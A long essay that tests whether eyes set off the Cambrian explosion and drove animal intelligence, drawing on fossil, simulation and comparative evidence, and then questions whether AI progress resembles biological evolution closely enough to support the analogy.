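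Stanford University's news report on a 2024 study describes one way to infer how much oxygen the ancient sea held. Geologists measure the metals uranium and molybdenum in black shale, a rock that forms on seabeds with little or no oxygen. These seabeds draw the two metals out of the water, so when they cover less of the ocean floor, more metal stays in the water and each sample of shale contains more. Before that study, researchers had found that the metals increased around the time of the explosion, which suggested that oxygen had risen to nearly modern levels.

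Richard Stockey, Erik Sperling and their colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Sustained increases in atmospheric oxygen and marine productivity* (2024). They found that much of the apparent rise in metals occurred because shale rich in organic carbon also traps more metal. After correcting for this, they found that metals increased only slightly before and during the early Cambrian, while organic carbon increased by about 70 percent. Ocean models can reproduce both results. In these models, oxygen in shallow water rises roughly in step with oxygen in the air, but most of the deep sea stays low in oxygen until the air holds at least a quarter of today's amount. A modest rise in atmospheric oxygen would therefore have helped animals on the shallow shelves, where most of them lived, but changed the deep sea little. Oxygen in the deep sea came close to modern levels only about 140 million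 years later.

Oxygen in shallow water rose only a little in absolute terms. Stockey and colleagues estimate that the water held at most 22 micromoles per kilogram for most of the era before the Cambrian, and between 22 and 63 in the Cambrian and the periods just after it. Physiologists class even the higher range as low in oxygen. Sperling argues that the increase could still have crossed important ecological thresholds, because animal communities in today's low-oxygen seas differ greatly over the same range. The extra organic carbon also points to more plankton, and so more food.

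The main weakness of this evidence is that the method cannot detect changes in oxygen shorter than about 10 million years, which is half the length of the explosion. It therefore cannot show whether oxygen rose before animals diversified or while they were diversifying. Erwin adds that shallow seas had held some oxygen, over 1 percent of present atmospheric levels, since about 800 million years ago, and that many simple animals need very little. He thinks the larger Cambrian animals probably needed the higher and steadier levels found after 560 million years ago, but he considers environmental changes necessary and not sufficient. Extra oxygen allows animals to grow large and active, but it does not determine whether they evolve legs, shells or eyes.

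Nicholas Butterfield, a palaeobiologist at Cambridge, thinks that complex animals caused the rise in oxygen that most researchers believe made those animals possible. He says in Quanta Magazine's *Complex Animals Led to More Oxygen, Says Maverick Theory* that single-celled relatives of animals had enough oxygen 1.6 billion years ago, and that what is enough for such a cell is enough for a fish. Early animals could have drawn oxygen towards themselves by beating the water with whip-like hairs. He attributes the long delay before the explosion to the difficulty of evolving the network of genes that builds an animal.

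In Butterfield's account, animals then changed the sea through their daily migrations. Many marine animals feed near the surface at night and spend the day in deeper water, where they digest their food and use up oxygen. This moves the demand for oxygen downwards, so the upper water gains oxygen and the low-oxygen zone sinks. The upper water also becomes clearer, so light reaches further down and predators can hunt by sight at greater depths. Larger and deeper-diving hunters push the low-oxygen zone down again, and the cycle repeats until it passes a tipping point.

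Timothy Lyons and Charles Diamond, geologists at the University of California, Riverside, object that oxygen levels often changed for reasons unrelated to animals. They point to the Devonian period, when large fish diversified just as land plants were adding oxygen to the air. It would be a strange coincidence if the fish had caused the rise. The 2024 study supports them on the date, since it places the oxygenation of the deep sea at about the time large forests appeared. Butterfield replies that the chemical estimates of ancient oxygen are unreliable. The survey of bristle worms is harder for him to answer, because it suggests that enough oxygen to keep a simple animal alive may be too little for a hunter. His feedback loop could still have operated after a rise in oxygen that animals did not cause had made active animals possible.

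### Hunting and burrowing without eyes

Predators can drive an arms race without being able to see. The oldest evidence of animals attacking large prey is holes drilled in *Cloudina*, a reef-building animal that lived in a mineral tube. Mitchell and Pates date these reefs to between 550 and 539 million years ago, at least 18 million years before the oldest fossil eyes. A predator that drills can find its prey by touch or smell. During the first 18 million years of the Cambrian, drill holes became more common and appeared in more groups of animals, and some predators began to crush shells. Armour was therefore already useful against predators that may have been blind.

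This explanation leaves open why hunting began when it did, and the likely answer is oxygen. It also has to account for the many millions of years between the first drill holes and the richest Cambrian faunas. Mitchell and Pates find such delays throughout the period, with a new way of life starting in a few species and affecting whole ecosystems much later. If they are right, Parker's problem is worse, because eyes that appeared 521 million years ago would have needed time to have an effect, and by then most of the explosion was over.

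Burrowing changed the seabed. In the Ediacaran, tough mats of microbes covered much of it, and animals lived on the mats or just beneath them. Between 539 and 521 million years ago, the maximum depth of burrows increased from about 6 centimetres to a metre. Erwin describes how burrowers alter the chemistry of the mud and so increase the growth of the organisms at the base of the food chain, which can then support more kinds of animal. Burrows also gave animals new places to live. Ediacaran animals occupied 12 of the possible combinations of where a marine animal lives, how it moves and how it feeds. Cambrian animals occupied 30, and living animals occupy 92.

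The change was gradual, however, and some of the old microbial mats survived well into the Cambrian. Burrowers also altered the fossil record by destroying mats that had helped preserve soft bodies. Some of the contrast between Ediacaran and Cambrian fossils may therefore come from how the animals were buried.

### Developmental genes

All animals with a left and a right side share a basic set of about 15,000 to 20,000 protein-coding genes. The differences between a worm and a crab come largely from regulatory genes, which switch other genes on and off as the embryo grows. Regulatory genes multiplied early in animal history. Erwin reports that sponges have about 31 homeobox genes, an important regulatory family. The last common ancestor of jellyfish and their relatives had about 61, and the last common ancestor of all two-sided animals had at least 82. Having more regulatory genes allowed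 more kinds of body to evolve from much the same basic set of genes.

Biologists who studied sea urchin embryos found that some of these genes form groups of five or six, called kernels, in which each gene helps to control the others. Disabling any one of them stops a whole region of the embryo from forming, so a kernel is very hard to change once it exists. The sea urchin's has lasted about 500 million years. Kernels could therefore explain why the basic body plans have stayed so stable since the Cambrian, which neither oxygen nor eyes can explain.

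Genetic changes do much less to explain when the explosion happened. One version of the genetic hypothesis traces it to the evolution of a gut in bilaterally symmetrical animals, about 650 million years ago. Smith and Harper object that this was more than 100 million years before the explosion. The genes had to be in place first, but whatever set off the explosion must have happened closer to 540 million years ago. The same reasoning applies to opsin genes, most of which had already duplicated before the Cambrian.

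### Smell, touch and sight together

Plotnick, Dornbos and Chen (2010) offer a broader sensory explanation in *Information landscapes and sensory ecology of the Cambrian Radiation*. They start with the signals around an animal, such as the smell of food, vibrations or reflected light. Each animal can detect only some of these signals, which make up its information landscape. Sense organs and the nerves behind them take resources to build and maintain, so an animal benefits from better ones only if the extra information improves its decisions enough to justify those resources.

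Sensing food from a distance would rarely have helped an animal on an Ediacaran microbial mat, because food lay almost everywhere and a grazer that wandered at random still ate. Then burrowers broke up the mats, animals grew larger, and predators appeared. Food now came in scattered lumps, such as the carcasses and faecal pellets Plotnick describes in earlier work. An animal that missed a signal could go hungry or be eaten. Larger animals that moved above the mud also entered turbulent water, where a smell arrives in irregular wisps. Plotnick thinks this may partly explain why sense organs came in pairs on the outside of the body. An animal with two antennae can compare the smell on its left and right and turn towards the stronger side.

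Plotnick and colleagues describe a "Cambrian Information Revolution", in which the sea became richer in information as animals became better at gathering and using it. They tested the idea on the Chengjiang fossils from southern China and found that the animals with eyes and antennae were broadly the ones whose way of life required them. Later counts suggest that sight did not stand out from the other senses. In 14 well-preserved Cambrian faunas, an average of 45 percent of the genera had eyes, and the same proportion had antennae, feelers or nostrils.

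Parker's account and this one differ most clearly over the order of events. If eyes came first, as Parker argues, armour, burrowing and active hunting should appear after them. If a more complicated sea favoured better senses, burrowing and hunting should appear first, followed by eyes and antennae together. The fossils fit the second order better, because drill holes and deep burrows are older than any known eye, and eyes and antennae both become common in rocks from about 521 million years ago.

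That last agreement is weaker than it looks, because very few soft-bodied fossils survive from the first 18 million years of the Cambrian. Eyes and antennae may seem to appear together only because good preservation resumes at that point. Wang and Shi, whose simulations traced a growing sensory range in fossil trails, also give the senses a larger causal role. In their view, the wider range turned random noise into useful signals and helped make heavier burrowing and new ways of life possible. The two proposals are compatible if better senses and a more complicated sea each promoted the other, and neither requires sight to have acted alone.

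### One cause or many

Smith and Harper think it is a mistake to search for a single cause. They propose a chain of events that probably began with a rise in sea level early in the Cambrian. The sea flooded continents that erosion had worn nearly flat, and washed loose minerals into the water. These included calcium, which animals could use to build shells, and phosphate, which fertilised plankton. The flooding also enlarged the area of seabed that was deep enough to escape ordinary waves but shallow enough to receive sunlight.

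Biological changes then fed back on one another. Predators evolved hard mouthparts and prey evolved shells, and each made the other more useful. Animals that moved into open water or dug into the mud created new opportunities for others. Smith told Live Science that one process could feed into another and possibly amplify it.

Other researchers also attribute the explosion to more than one cause. Zhang and Shu (2014), in *Causes and consequences of the Cambrian explosion*, argue that the environment crossed critical thresholds and that an "ecological snowball" followed. Chipman, in *An increase in animal diversity was facilitated by ecologically-driven brain complexity*, describes a cascade of linked events, each with numerous causes. Mitchell and Pates also consider a range of processes likely, partly because groups diversified at different times, some only after the Cambrian. The biologist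 Kevin Peterson told The New York Times in 2013 that researchers were "long past identifying single triggers".

Researchers agree less about the links themselves. Philip Donoghue of the University of Bristol told the newspaper that Smith and Harper had not yet established the links firmly enough, and that if animals diversified earlier than their fossils suggest, the causes must be earlier too. Erwin thinks the influx of minerals probably came too late to have much effect on evolution, which counts against the proposed trigger. A scheme with many feedback loops is also hard to refute, because almost any discovery can be made to fit it. It becomes testable when its supporters specify an order of events, for instance that the phosphate arrived before plankton increased.

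A more radical argument, from the philosophy of science, is that even a complete chain would not be the single explanation of the explosion. On this view the explosion has several aspects, each with its own causes, and nobody can merge these into one account even in principle. A change in oxygen might explain why animals diversified about 540 million years ago and not 100 million years earlier. An explanation of why so many of them grew shells has to involve predators and calcium. Kernels might explain why so few new body plans have appeared since, but they explain little about the timing or the shells.

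This argument makes a persuasive case for asking precise questions. Smith and Harper note that "explosion" can mean the first appearance of animal groups, their later diversification or the rise of modern food webs. The claim that the causes cannot be combined even in principle is harder to accept. More oxygen may have allowed more hunting, which favoured shells, and a historian of life can combine these causes in one account without requiring any single factor, including sight, to explain all of it.

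### Four roles for sight

The evolution of sight could have been related to the explosion in four ways. It could have been a trigger, starting a diversification that was otherwise ready to happen. It could have been a necessary condition, which the explosion required but which might have existed for a long time without any effect. It could have been an amplifier, strengthening a diversification that something else began. Or it could have been a by-product, resulting from the diversification and contributing little to it.

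Popular accounts often leave unclear whether vision triggered the Cambrian explosion or amplified it. The Natural History Museum, for example, calls the eye a likely "catalyst" that set off an arms race. A chemical catalyst speeds up a reaction, which would make the eye an amplifier, but setting off an arms race would make it a trigger.

A trigger and a necessary condition are especially easy to confuse. *Expanding the causal menu* (Planer and Pain, 2024), a philosophical paper on human evolution, distinguishes factors that could make a difference from factors that actually did. Sunlight, for example, was necessary for eyes to be useful, but it had shone on the sea for billions of years, so it cannot explain why the explosion happened 540 million years ago. Parker tried to solve this problem by speculating about fog and interstellar dust, which could have changed the light at the right time.

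The order of events helps to narrow down the role of sight. All dates are in millions of years ago.

| Change | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided animals evolve a gut | About 650 | Smith and Harper |
| Oxygen in shallow seas becomes more stable | About 560 | Erwin |
| Animals graze and move about on the seabed | 558 to 550 | Mitchell and Pates |
| Predators drill into mineral tubes | 550 to 539 | Mitchell and Pates |
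| Burrows deepen from about 6 centimetres to a metre | 539 to 521 | Mitchell and Pates |
| Eyes and antennae appear as fossils | From about 521 | Mitchell and Pates |

Given these dates, sight did not trigger the explosion, unless much older image-forming eyes remain undiscovered. Sight was also not necessary for the explosion as a whole, because hunting, shells and deep burrows all appear before the first known eyes, and most phyla never evolved image-forming eyes. It may have been necessary for some results, such as bright warning colours or large swimming hunters like *Anomalocaris*.

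The evidence best fits the view that eyes improved because animals were already moving, hunting and hiding, and that better eyes then intensified this activity. Sight has the same role in Butterfield's loop, where hunters that can see push the low-oxygen zone deeper only after other animals have begun to clear the water. Nobody has measured how much sight added, so its effect could have been large or slight.

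Whether sight triggered an arms race or amplified one matters for the analogy with machines, because an amplifier supports a much weaker forecast. Suppose that hunters tracking prey by smell eat 2 percent of a soft-bodied species each year, and that sight lets them catch three times as many. The loss rises to 6 percent, and a shell becomes far more valuable. In a sea without hunters, the same improvement in eyesight causes no losses, so the species has no more need of a shell than before. The date of the first good eyes would be enough to predict an arms race if sight were a trigger, but if it is an amplifier, a forecaster must also know whether hunting has begun, how heavy the losses already are, and what else might hold the hunters back, such as a shortage of oxygen.

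## Whether sight made animals more intelligent

The argument's second premise, that eyes led to intelligence, may be true even if eyes did not set off the Cambrian explosion. The premise needs an explanation of why better sight would make better thinking more useful, and Malcolm MacIver, a neuroscientist and engineer at Northwestern University, has worked out a detailed one. He argues that an animal that notices a predator a second before an attack can only react, whereas one that notices it from far away has time to compare several plans.

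### Seeing further through air

In shallow fresh water, light travels 10 centimetres to 2 metres before it is absorbed or scattered, compared with 25 to 100 kilometres in air, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Did Life Move to Land?* (2017). Most of what a fish can see is therefore already within striking range. *A short natural history of mental time travels* links this to the very fast escape responses of fish, which depend on a special nerve pathway in the brain.

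MacIver and the palaeontologist Lars Schmitz measured the eye sockets of 59 skulls from the period when vertebrates moved onto land. The average socket grew from 13 to 36 millimetres. In animals that later returned to the water, it shrank to 14. MacIver and Schmitz then calculated how far eyes of the two sizes could see.

| | Smaller eyes | Larger eyes |
|---|---|---|
| In water | Just over 6 metres | Nearly 7 metres |
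| In air | 200 metres | 600 metres |

Large eyes take a lot of energy to maintain, and they would have extended the animal's visual range by less than a metre in water, but they tripled it in air. Most of the total gain came from seeing through air instead of water, since even the smaller eyes saw about thirty times further in air. EARTH Magazine's *Evolution of eyes, not limbs, led fish onto land* gives a millionfold increase in the volume an animal can watch, which is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in range in every direction.

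The larger eyes appeared well before working limbs, in fish that still lived entirely in water. MacIver infers that these fish hunted like crocodiles, with their eyes above the surface, and that limbs gradually evolved because they helped the fish reach prey they could see on the shore.

This account fits the second premise less well than it first seems to. Northwestern University's *Vision not limbs led fish onto land 385 million years ago* (2017) dates the change to more than 130 million years after the four-eyed fish of the Cambrian. Vertebrates had camera eyes throughout that time. If MacIver is right, those eyes mainly helped them react, and planning became useful when they began looking through air.

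### When planning pays

A skull can show how large an animal's eyes were, but not whether the animal planned. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, therefore simulated a prey animal that must cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. A predator moves one and a half times as fast as the prey on average, chasing it on about three moves in four and otherwise moving at random.

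The simulated prey chooses its moves by planning or by habit. A planner imagines its own possible moves and the predator's replies, and plans again after every move. The researchers let it imagine between 1 and 5,000 future positions. With four directions available at each move, 5,000 positions are enough to look six moves ahead (4⁶ = 4,096), but the shortest route to safety takes fourteen. A prey acting from habit picks a route that has worked before and follows it to the end, whatever the predator does. Mugan and MacIver took these routes from the best planner's successful escapes, so both kinds of prey started with the same knowledge, and any difference in survival would come from flexibility.

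In the first experiment the grid was empty, like open water, and the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. The researchers ran 100 trials for each of the predator's 20 starting positions. Prey that saw farther survived more often and gained more from extra planning. But at every visual range, prey acting on habit did about as well as prey using the best planning, because nearly all successful escapes followed the same simple route along the edge.

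The second experiment added obstacles, and the prey could see across the whole grid except where one blocked its view. Mugan and MacIver measured clutter as entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the share of squares that obstacles fill. They built 20 layouts at each of ten levels of clutter. Planning clearly beat habit only when H was between 0.4 and 0.6, which corresponds to obstacles on roughly 8 to 15 percent of the squares. With fewer obstacles there was little cover, and with more there were few routes to choose from. In between, planners hid behind obstacles and lured the predator the wrong way. This depended on long sight. When the researchers limited the prey's view to five squares or fewer in layouts of this kind, planners did no better than prey with a full view that acted from habit.

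Mugan and MacIver compared their layouts with measurements of real habitats. The layouts where planning helped resembled savannas, where open ground alternates with patches of cover. Savannas are less empty than a flat seabed but less crowded than coral reefs and salt marshes.

So distant sight favours planning, but only in some landscapes. Unlike a real animal, the simulated prey knew the whole map and how the predator chose its moves, and it used no energy to think. The experiment measures how much planning would benefit an animal that can already do it. It doesn't show whether that benefit was large enough to make brains grow, and *From water to land* says only that the longer range of sight "may have driven" the growth of brain complexity on land.

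Living animals partly fit the pattern. Mugan and MacIver point out that jumping spiders and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, show the best evidence of planning among invertebrates and see far more sharply than most others. However, cephalopods live in water, as do the groupers and moray eels that hunt together. Reptiles are a bigger problem for the premise, because many live on land and see well, yet there is little evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning also requires a large, warm brain, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step.

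Barbara Finlay, an evolutionary neuroscientist at Cornell University, told Quanta Magazine that she did not think the ability to plan "suddenly arose only with vision". She gave the example of salmon, which use smell to migrate upstream. Mugan and MacIver accept much of this. They think planning probably first evolved for slower problems, such as working out a route around a predator's den by smell, and that long-range vision later extended it to moving threats. On this account, sight contributed to intelligence by improving an ability that other senses had already made useful.

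### Eyes and larger brains

Comparisons between living species offer a more direct test. If sight favours intelligence, animals that rely on it more should have larger brains. The anthropologist Robert Barton reported in 1998 that primates with large brains for their body size also have relatively large visual areas. The number of cells in one visual pathway, which carries colour and fine detail, rose with brain size, fruit-eating and social group size. In 2006 Christopher Kirk used the width of the optic nerve, and of the hole in the skull it passes through, as a measure of how much visual information reaches the brain. He found that this measure rose with relative brain size in primates and carnivores.

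The history of primates makes a visual explanation plausible. *Representational specializations of the hippocampus in phylogenetic perspective* describes how early ancestors of monkeys and apes switched from feeding at night to feeding by day and evolved a fovea, the small central patch of the retina that gives the sharpest sight. Mugan and MacIver add that monkeys and apes have a larger cortex than other mammals relative to the older brain regions that deal with smell and memory.

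These findings are weaker evidence about intelligence than about brains. Much of a primate's brain processes vision, so a species that needs more visual processing will have a larger brain even if it reasons no better. The direction of cause is also uncertain. A fruit-eater has to recognise ripe fruit by colour and remember where the trees are, so its diet could have favoured better eyes and a better memory separately.

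A similar problem affects the evidence from the first vertebrates. *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* (Feinberg and Mallatt, 2013) compares vertebrates with their closest living relatives, the sea squirts and the small, fish-shaped lancelets. These relatives have tiny eyes that form no images. They also lack a telencephalon, the front part of the brain, from which the cortex develops in mammals. All vertebrates have one, and the camera eye seems to have appeared in the same lineage.

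Feinberg and Mallatt discuss neural maps, in which the arrangement of nerve cells matches the arrangement of what the animal senses. On the retina, for instance, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the scene, and the brain's visual centres preserve this order. Feinberg and Mallatt propose that vision may have been the first conscious sense, and that vision and the other senses together turned a nervous system built for reflexes into an "image forming" brain that maps the world and the body.

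Their theory is about consciousness, and an animal could have conscious sight without being able to plan or solve problems. The shared timing also doesn't show that eyes caused the forebrain to evolve. In fish and amphibians, the best-documented visual maps are in the optic tectum, which is part of the midbrain, so a fish can make good use of its eyes without a cortex. Some evidence also suggests that the relatives' eyes became simpler over time. If so, the common ancestor saw a little better than a lancelet does, and the contrast is less sharp.

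### Eyes with little intelligence

Sight is not sufficient for intelligence, since box jellyfish have good eyes but did not become intelligent. The Caribbean species *Tripedalia cystophora* is about the size of a fingernail and has 24 eyes, six on each of four sense organs called rhopalia. *Cubozoan genome illuminates functional diversification of opsins and photoreceptor evolution* describes two of the six eyes in each group as having a lens and a retina, much like those of vertebrates. The other four are simple pits and slits.

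The jellyfish has no central brain. *Setting the Pace* explains that each quarter of its body has its own nerve centre, and that a ring-shaped nerve carries signals between them. It still hunts small crustaceans among mangrove roots without tearing its thin skin. According to *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation*, when a root comes into view, the bell beats faster and contracts later on the side facing the root, and the jellyfish turns away.

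Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and their colleagues showed in 2023 that the jellyfish can also learn to do this better. They put the animals in a tank with faint grey bars on the wall, which looked like distant roots. At first the jellyfish bumped into the wall, but soon learned to turn in time. The team then tested rhopalia removed from the animals, pairing the sight of a bar with a signal that imitated a collision. According to Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain*, a rhopalium learned to respond to the bar after five training sessions, but learned nothing when the two signals did not coincide. This means the organ that carries the eyes also does the learning. It has about a thousand nerve cells, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023).

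Box jellyfish are evidence that sight is not sufficient for intelligence. They have eyes with lenses, steer by sight, and learn from what they see, but nobody has found anything like planning in them. A defender of the premise that sight leads to intelligence can answer that a lens does not guarantee useful sight, and that jellyfish respond to broad patterns of light without picking out objects. On this view, intelligence comes from the ability to recognise objects.

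Scallops are a stronger counterexample than jellyfish to the claim that sight is sufficient for intelligence. They have up to 200 eyes along the edge of the shell, each with a curved mirror that focuses an image, but they respond to a threat mostly by shutting the shell or clapping it to swim off. This is probably because an animal that sits on the seabed and filters its food has few decisions that a better brain could improve. Image-forming eyes seem to make a better brain useful mainly in animals that can move quickly and choose between actions. Neither jellyfish nor scallops show whether sight is necessary for intelligence.

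### Intelligence through other senses

Bats and dolphins are relevant to whether sight is necessary. Most bats navigate and hunt at night by calling and listening for echoes, and dolphins do the same with clicks. Mugan and MacIver note that under water, echolocation has a much longer range than sight. They class it with vision as an "imaging system" because both senses, unlike smell, touch and ordinary hearing, pick out obstacles in fine detail and quickly enough to follow a moving target.

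Echolocation can give a dolphin the long warning that a fish lacks, without depending on light. That supports a broader version of MacIver's argument, in which any detailed sense that works at a distance can make planning worthwhile. But bats and dolphins are not blind, and both descend from mammals that could see. Their ability to guide complex behaviour largely by sound is evidence that using intelligence doesn't require sight, but not that intelligence would have evolved in a lineage that never had eyes. The same limit applies to evidence from people born blind, who inherit brains that evolved in sighted ancestors.

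The best counterexample to the claim that animals needed sight to evolve intelligence would be an intelligent animal with no sighted ancestors, and none is known. This is only weak support for the claim, because eyes are so useful to active animals that nearly all their lineages have them, whether or not sight contributed to their intelligence.

The history of mammal brains may be better evidence. Mugan and MacIver cite strong evidence that the brain expanded early in mammals' history, which they link to navigating by smell. If they are right, smell drove at least one major increase in brain size. That counts against vision as the main cause of larger brains, but it does not refute the claim that vision is necessary for intelligence, because these mammals had eyes.

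### Learning as a rival to sight

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka offer a different explanation of both the Cambrian explosion and the first minds. In 2010 they proposed that associative learning helped to drive the explosion. Associative learning is the ability to connect one event with another, such as a smell with food, or an action with its result. An animal that learns this way can adapt within its lifetime and use new habitats. It also becomes more dangerous to its prey and rivals, and an arms race can follow. Animals can learn such connections through smell or touch as well as sight, so the proposal gives vision no special role.

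Feinberg and Mallatt report that Ginsburg and Jablonka also link this kind of learning to the origin of consciousness, which they place in the first worm-like animals of the Ediacaran. Feinberg and Mallatt disagree, arguing that worms and sea slugs learn but have nervous systems too simple for consciousness, and that even computers can be programmed to learn without it. This objection matters little for intelligence, because the ability to learn is part of intelligence whether or not the learner is conscious. Sight, by contrast, only supplies information that an animal may or may not use well.

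In 2021, *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* reported that attempts to show associative learning in jellyfish and their relatives had failed, apart from one result in a sea anemone that later work did not replicate. The 2023 jellyfish experiments overturned this, and they help the proposal by showing that associative learning needs neither a brain nor many nerve cells. But Bielecki suspects that nerve cells have been able to learn since they first evolved. If so, associative learning is older than the split between jellyfish and worms and, like the early opsin genes, too old to explain the timing of the explosion. Ginsburg and Jablonka could reply that jellyfish evolved the ability separately. Testing more species from the jellyfish phylum would help settle this.

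Even if the dates could be reconciled, associative learning would explain only the first step toward greater intelligence. A jellyfish that turns away from a grey bar is doing something much simpler than a leopard that waits behind a bush. The learning hypothesis concerns how animals began to benefit from experience, so it is compatible with MacIver's, which concerns when imagining the future became useful.

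### Artificial animals with evolving eyes

Researchers can't rerun evolution with different eyes, so some simulate a simplified version of it. *What if eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), evolved the eyes of artificial animals in a virtual world. The team included Nilsson, who had earlier estimated how fast a camera eye could evolve.

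Each artificial animal is a sphere with eyes and a small neural network. A search algorithm varies the eyes in a population of 16 and bases each new generation on the designs that did best. Animals inherit these eye designs but not their parents' skills. Each new network learns from scratch, by trial and error over as many as a million steps, to act on what the eyes detect.

In the first experiment, every population began with one eye with a single light-sensitive cell. Some populations had to run through a striped maze without touching the walls. Others had to find a ball representing food among balls representing poison, which differed from it only in the orientation of their surface pattern. The researchers repeated both versions five times with different random starting points.

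The two tasks produced different eyes. By generation 50, most of the maze-runners had seven simple eyes spread around the body, each with four light-sensitive cells, which gave them a wide view for avoiding walls. The food-finders had two forward-facing eyes, each with a grid of 15 by 15 cells, which gave them the fine detail needed to tell similar objects apart from a distance.

In the second experiment, the researchers kept the food-finders' eyes and at first let only pupil size change. The pupil shrank almost to a pinhole, which made the image sharper but dimmer, as in Nilsson and Pelger's model. After 30 generations, they also allowed a light-bending element to evolve. Performance dipped initially, but from about generation 50 the element became a focusing lens, and the animals could combine a sharp image with a wide pupil.

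The third experiment, on brain size, is the closest to the second premise. The researchers set the sharpness of the eyes, the size of the network and the number of past images it could use, then measured performance on the maze, the food task and a version with moving balls. Performance rose roughly in proportion to N^0.69 in the maze, N^0.74 in the food task and N^0.59 with moving balls, where N is the number of adjustable connections in the network. Doubling N therefore multiplied performance by about 1.5 to 1.7.

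With blurry eyes, a larger network soon stopped helping because the images lacked the necessary detail. Sharper eyes also helped less and less when the network was small. Access to more past images partly made up for a small network, especially when the balls moved. The food task required sharper sight than the other two tasks.

Eyes and processing capacity therefore limited each other. This may help explain why large eyes and large brains often go together in animals, since improving one makes improving the other more useful. But it does not show that sight makes brains grow, because the researchers chose the sizes of the networks and brains could not evolve in response to better eyes. Besides sight, the artificial animals had only a signal when they touched something and a record of their last action. If they had depended on smell instead, a blurred sense of smell would presumably have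 held them back in the same way.

On their project's website, Tiwary and colleagues describe the virtual world as a way to "replay evolution", but in their paper they say more carefully that they recreated the process of evolution without imitating its historical timeline. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024), which simulates the evolution of colour vision, likewise presents its method as a way to test hypotheses. Such a simulation can show that one pressure is enough to produce a certain kind of eye under stated conditions, and what happens when a researcher changes one of those conditions. Researchers need evidence from fossils and living species to determine whether the same pressure shaped real animals.

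The maze-runners' clustered cells resemble the eyes of strepsipterans, an unusual group of parasitic insects, rather than the compound eyes of most insects. Tiwary and colleagues think this is because their model leaves out features that make compound eyes successful, such as the way nerve cells pool signals from neighbouring units.

A proper test of the second premise would let the network's size evolve, make each extra nerve cell use energy, and compare animals that see with animals that smell or echolocate. According to Tiwary and colleagues, their software already allows the network's structure to mutate, but they have not presented any such experiments.

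## How far AI progress resembles biological evolution

The argument's third premise is that AI develops like evolution in the relevant respects. Unless it does, nothing would follow about machines even if eyes had caused both the Cambrian explosion and the growth of animal intelligence.

An argument by analogy predicts that one case will turn out like a similar case whose outcome is known. Any two things have something in common, so similarities alone prove little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with swans and line segments. Among swans, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect line segments of equal length to do so, because the shared rules have nothing to do with why swans gather.

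Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set a stricter standard for analogies in 1966. The features the two cases share must be causally connected to the outcome in the known case, and the other case must not be known to lack an essential cause of that outcome. By this standard, whatever made sight so important for animals must also be at work in AI, and it isn't enough that animals and computers both gained sight and then changed quickly.

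Hesse's standard may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed a dozen properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including colour, a crooked path and the ability to melt metal. He inferred, without knowing the cause, that a pointed metal rod would attract lightning as it attracted electricity. But he treated this inference as a reason to run an experiment. An analogy can make an idea worth investigating without making it probable.

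Li often uses evolution in this weaker way. In a June 2025 talk transcribed by The Singju Post, she said that when she looks for her next research problem, she asks what evolution or brain development has done. ImageNet, which she modelled partly on how much a child sees, suggests that this approach can produce good research ideas, though evolution may still be a poor basis for forecasts.

### Animals, neural networks and companies

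In Parker's account, sight changed animals' bodies through natural selection over many generations. The possible counterparts to this process in AI are the training of a single neural network and the AI industry as a whole.

| | Cambrian animals | A neural network in training | The AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Bodies and behaviour, through random changes in genes | The strengths of the network's connections | Designs, training data and products |
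| What selects | Survival and reproduction | A score that the developers choose | Test results, customers and investors |
| What passes on | Genes, but little of what an animal learned | Every adjustment, from one step to the next | Code, data and published methods |
| What competes | Predators, prey and rivals for food | Usually nothing | Companies and research groups |
| What people measure | Kinds of animal in the fossil record | Errors on a task | Abilities, users and revenue |

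Training a neural network differs from evolution in how changes arise. Mutations occur whether or not they help the animal, and selection then removes many of the harmful ones. In training, a computer calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the network's errors, then adjusts all the connections to reduce those errors. A network can therefore improve without a population of rivals.

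AI training also usually involves no opponents. Cats do not become harder to recognise as a network learns to recognise them. Some AI systems do learn through an arms race, such as AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. But AlphaZero received the board position directly as data, not as an image, so an arms race in AI does not require vision.

One company's success with machine vision puts pressure on its competitors, which usually respond by adding a similar feature to their own products. Some Cambrian animals also responded to vision in other animals by evolving eyes, but others evolved shells or burrowed, and those different responses would have produced new kinds of body. Competition between companies that copy one another can improve their products without making them more varied.

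The Cambrian explosion was a growth in the variety of bodies, not in intelligence. Its closest counterpart in robotics would be an increase from three kinds of robot on sale to three hundred, even if none was more intelligent than the original three. By contrast, a single program that learned to do everything people can do would be a huge advance in intelligence but would add only one new AI system. Li's remark that a new AI tool appears every week is about variety, and many of those tools run on the same few language models.

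Some differences between evolution and AI favour faster progress in AI. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that natural selection was not directed at intelligence. A better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a very dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it learns. Much of selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, as when parasites and immune systems evolve in response to each other. AI developers can select for ability directly. AI could therefore advance much faster than animal intelligence did, but the speed would come from a difference between AI and evolution, so it would not support the analogy.

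### The age of a skill and its difficulty

Li also argues that spatial intelligence is a fundamental problem for AI because it took so long to evolve. In her June 2025 talk, she said that human language developed in about 300,000 to 500,000 years, whereas the ability to understand and act in a three-dimensional world took 540 million.

Her two figures measure different things. The 540 million years run from the first eyes to the present and include all the later evolution of vision, while the figure for language is roughly the time language took to appear. A good eye may have taken no longer to evolve. In Nilsson and Pelger's model, a flat patch of cells became a camera eye in less than 400,000 years. Li could reply that she means the whole ability to make sense of space, not just the eye. But language also builds on older abilities, such as hearing and memory, and by the same reasoning their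 history should count towards its age.

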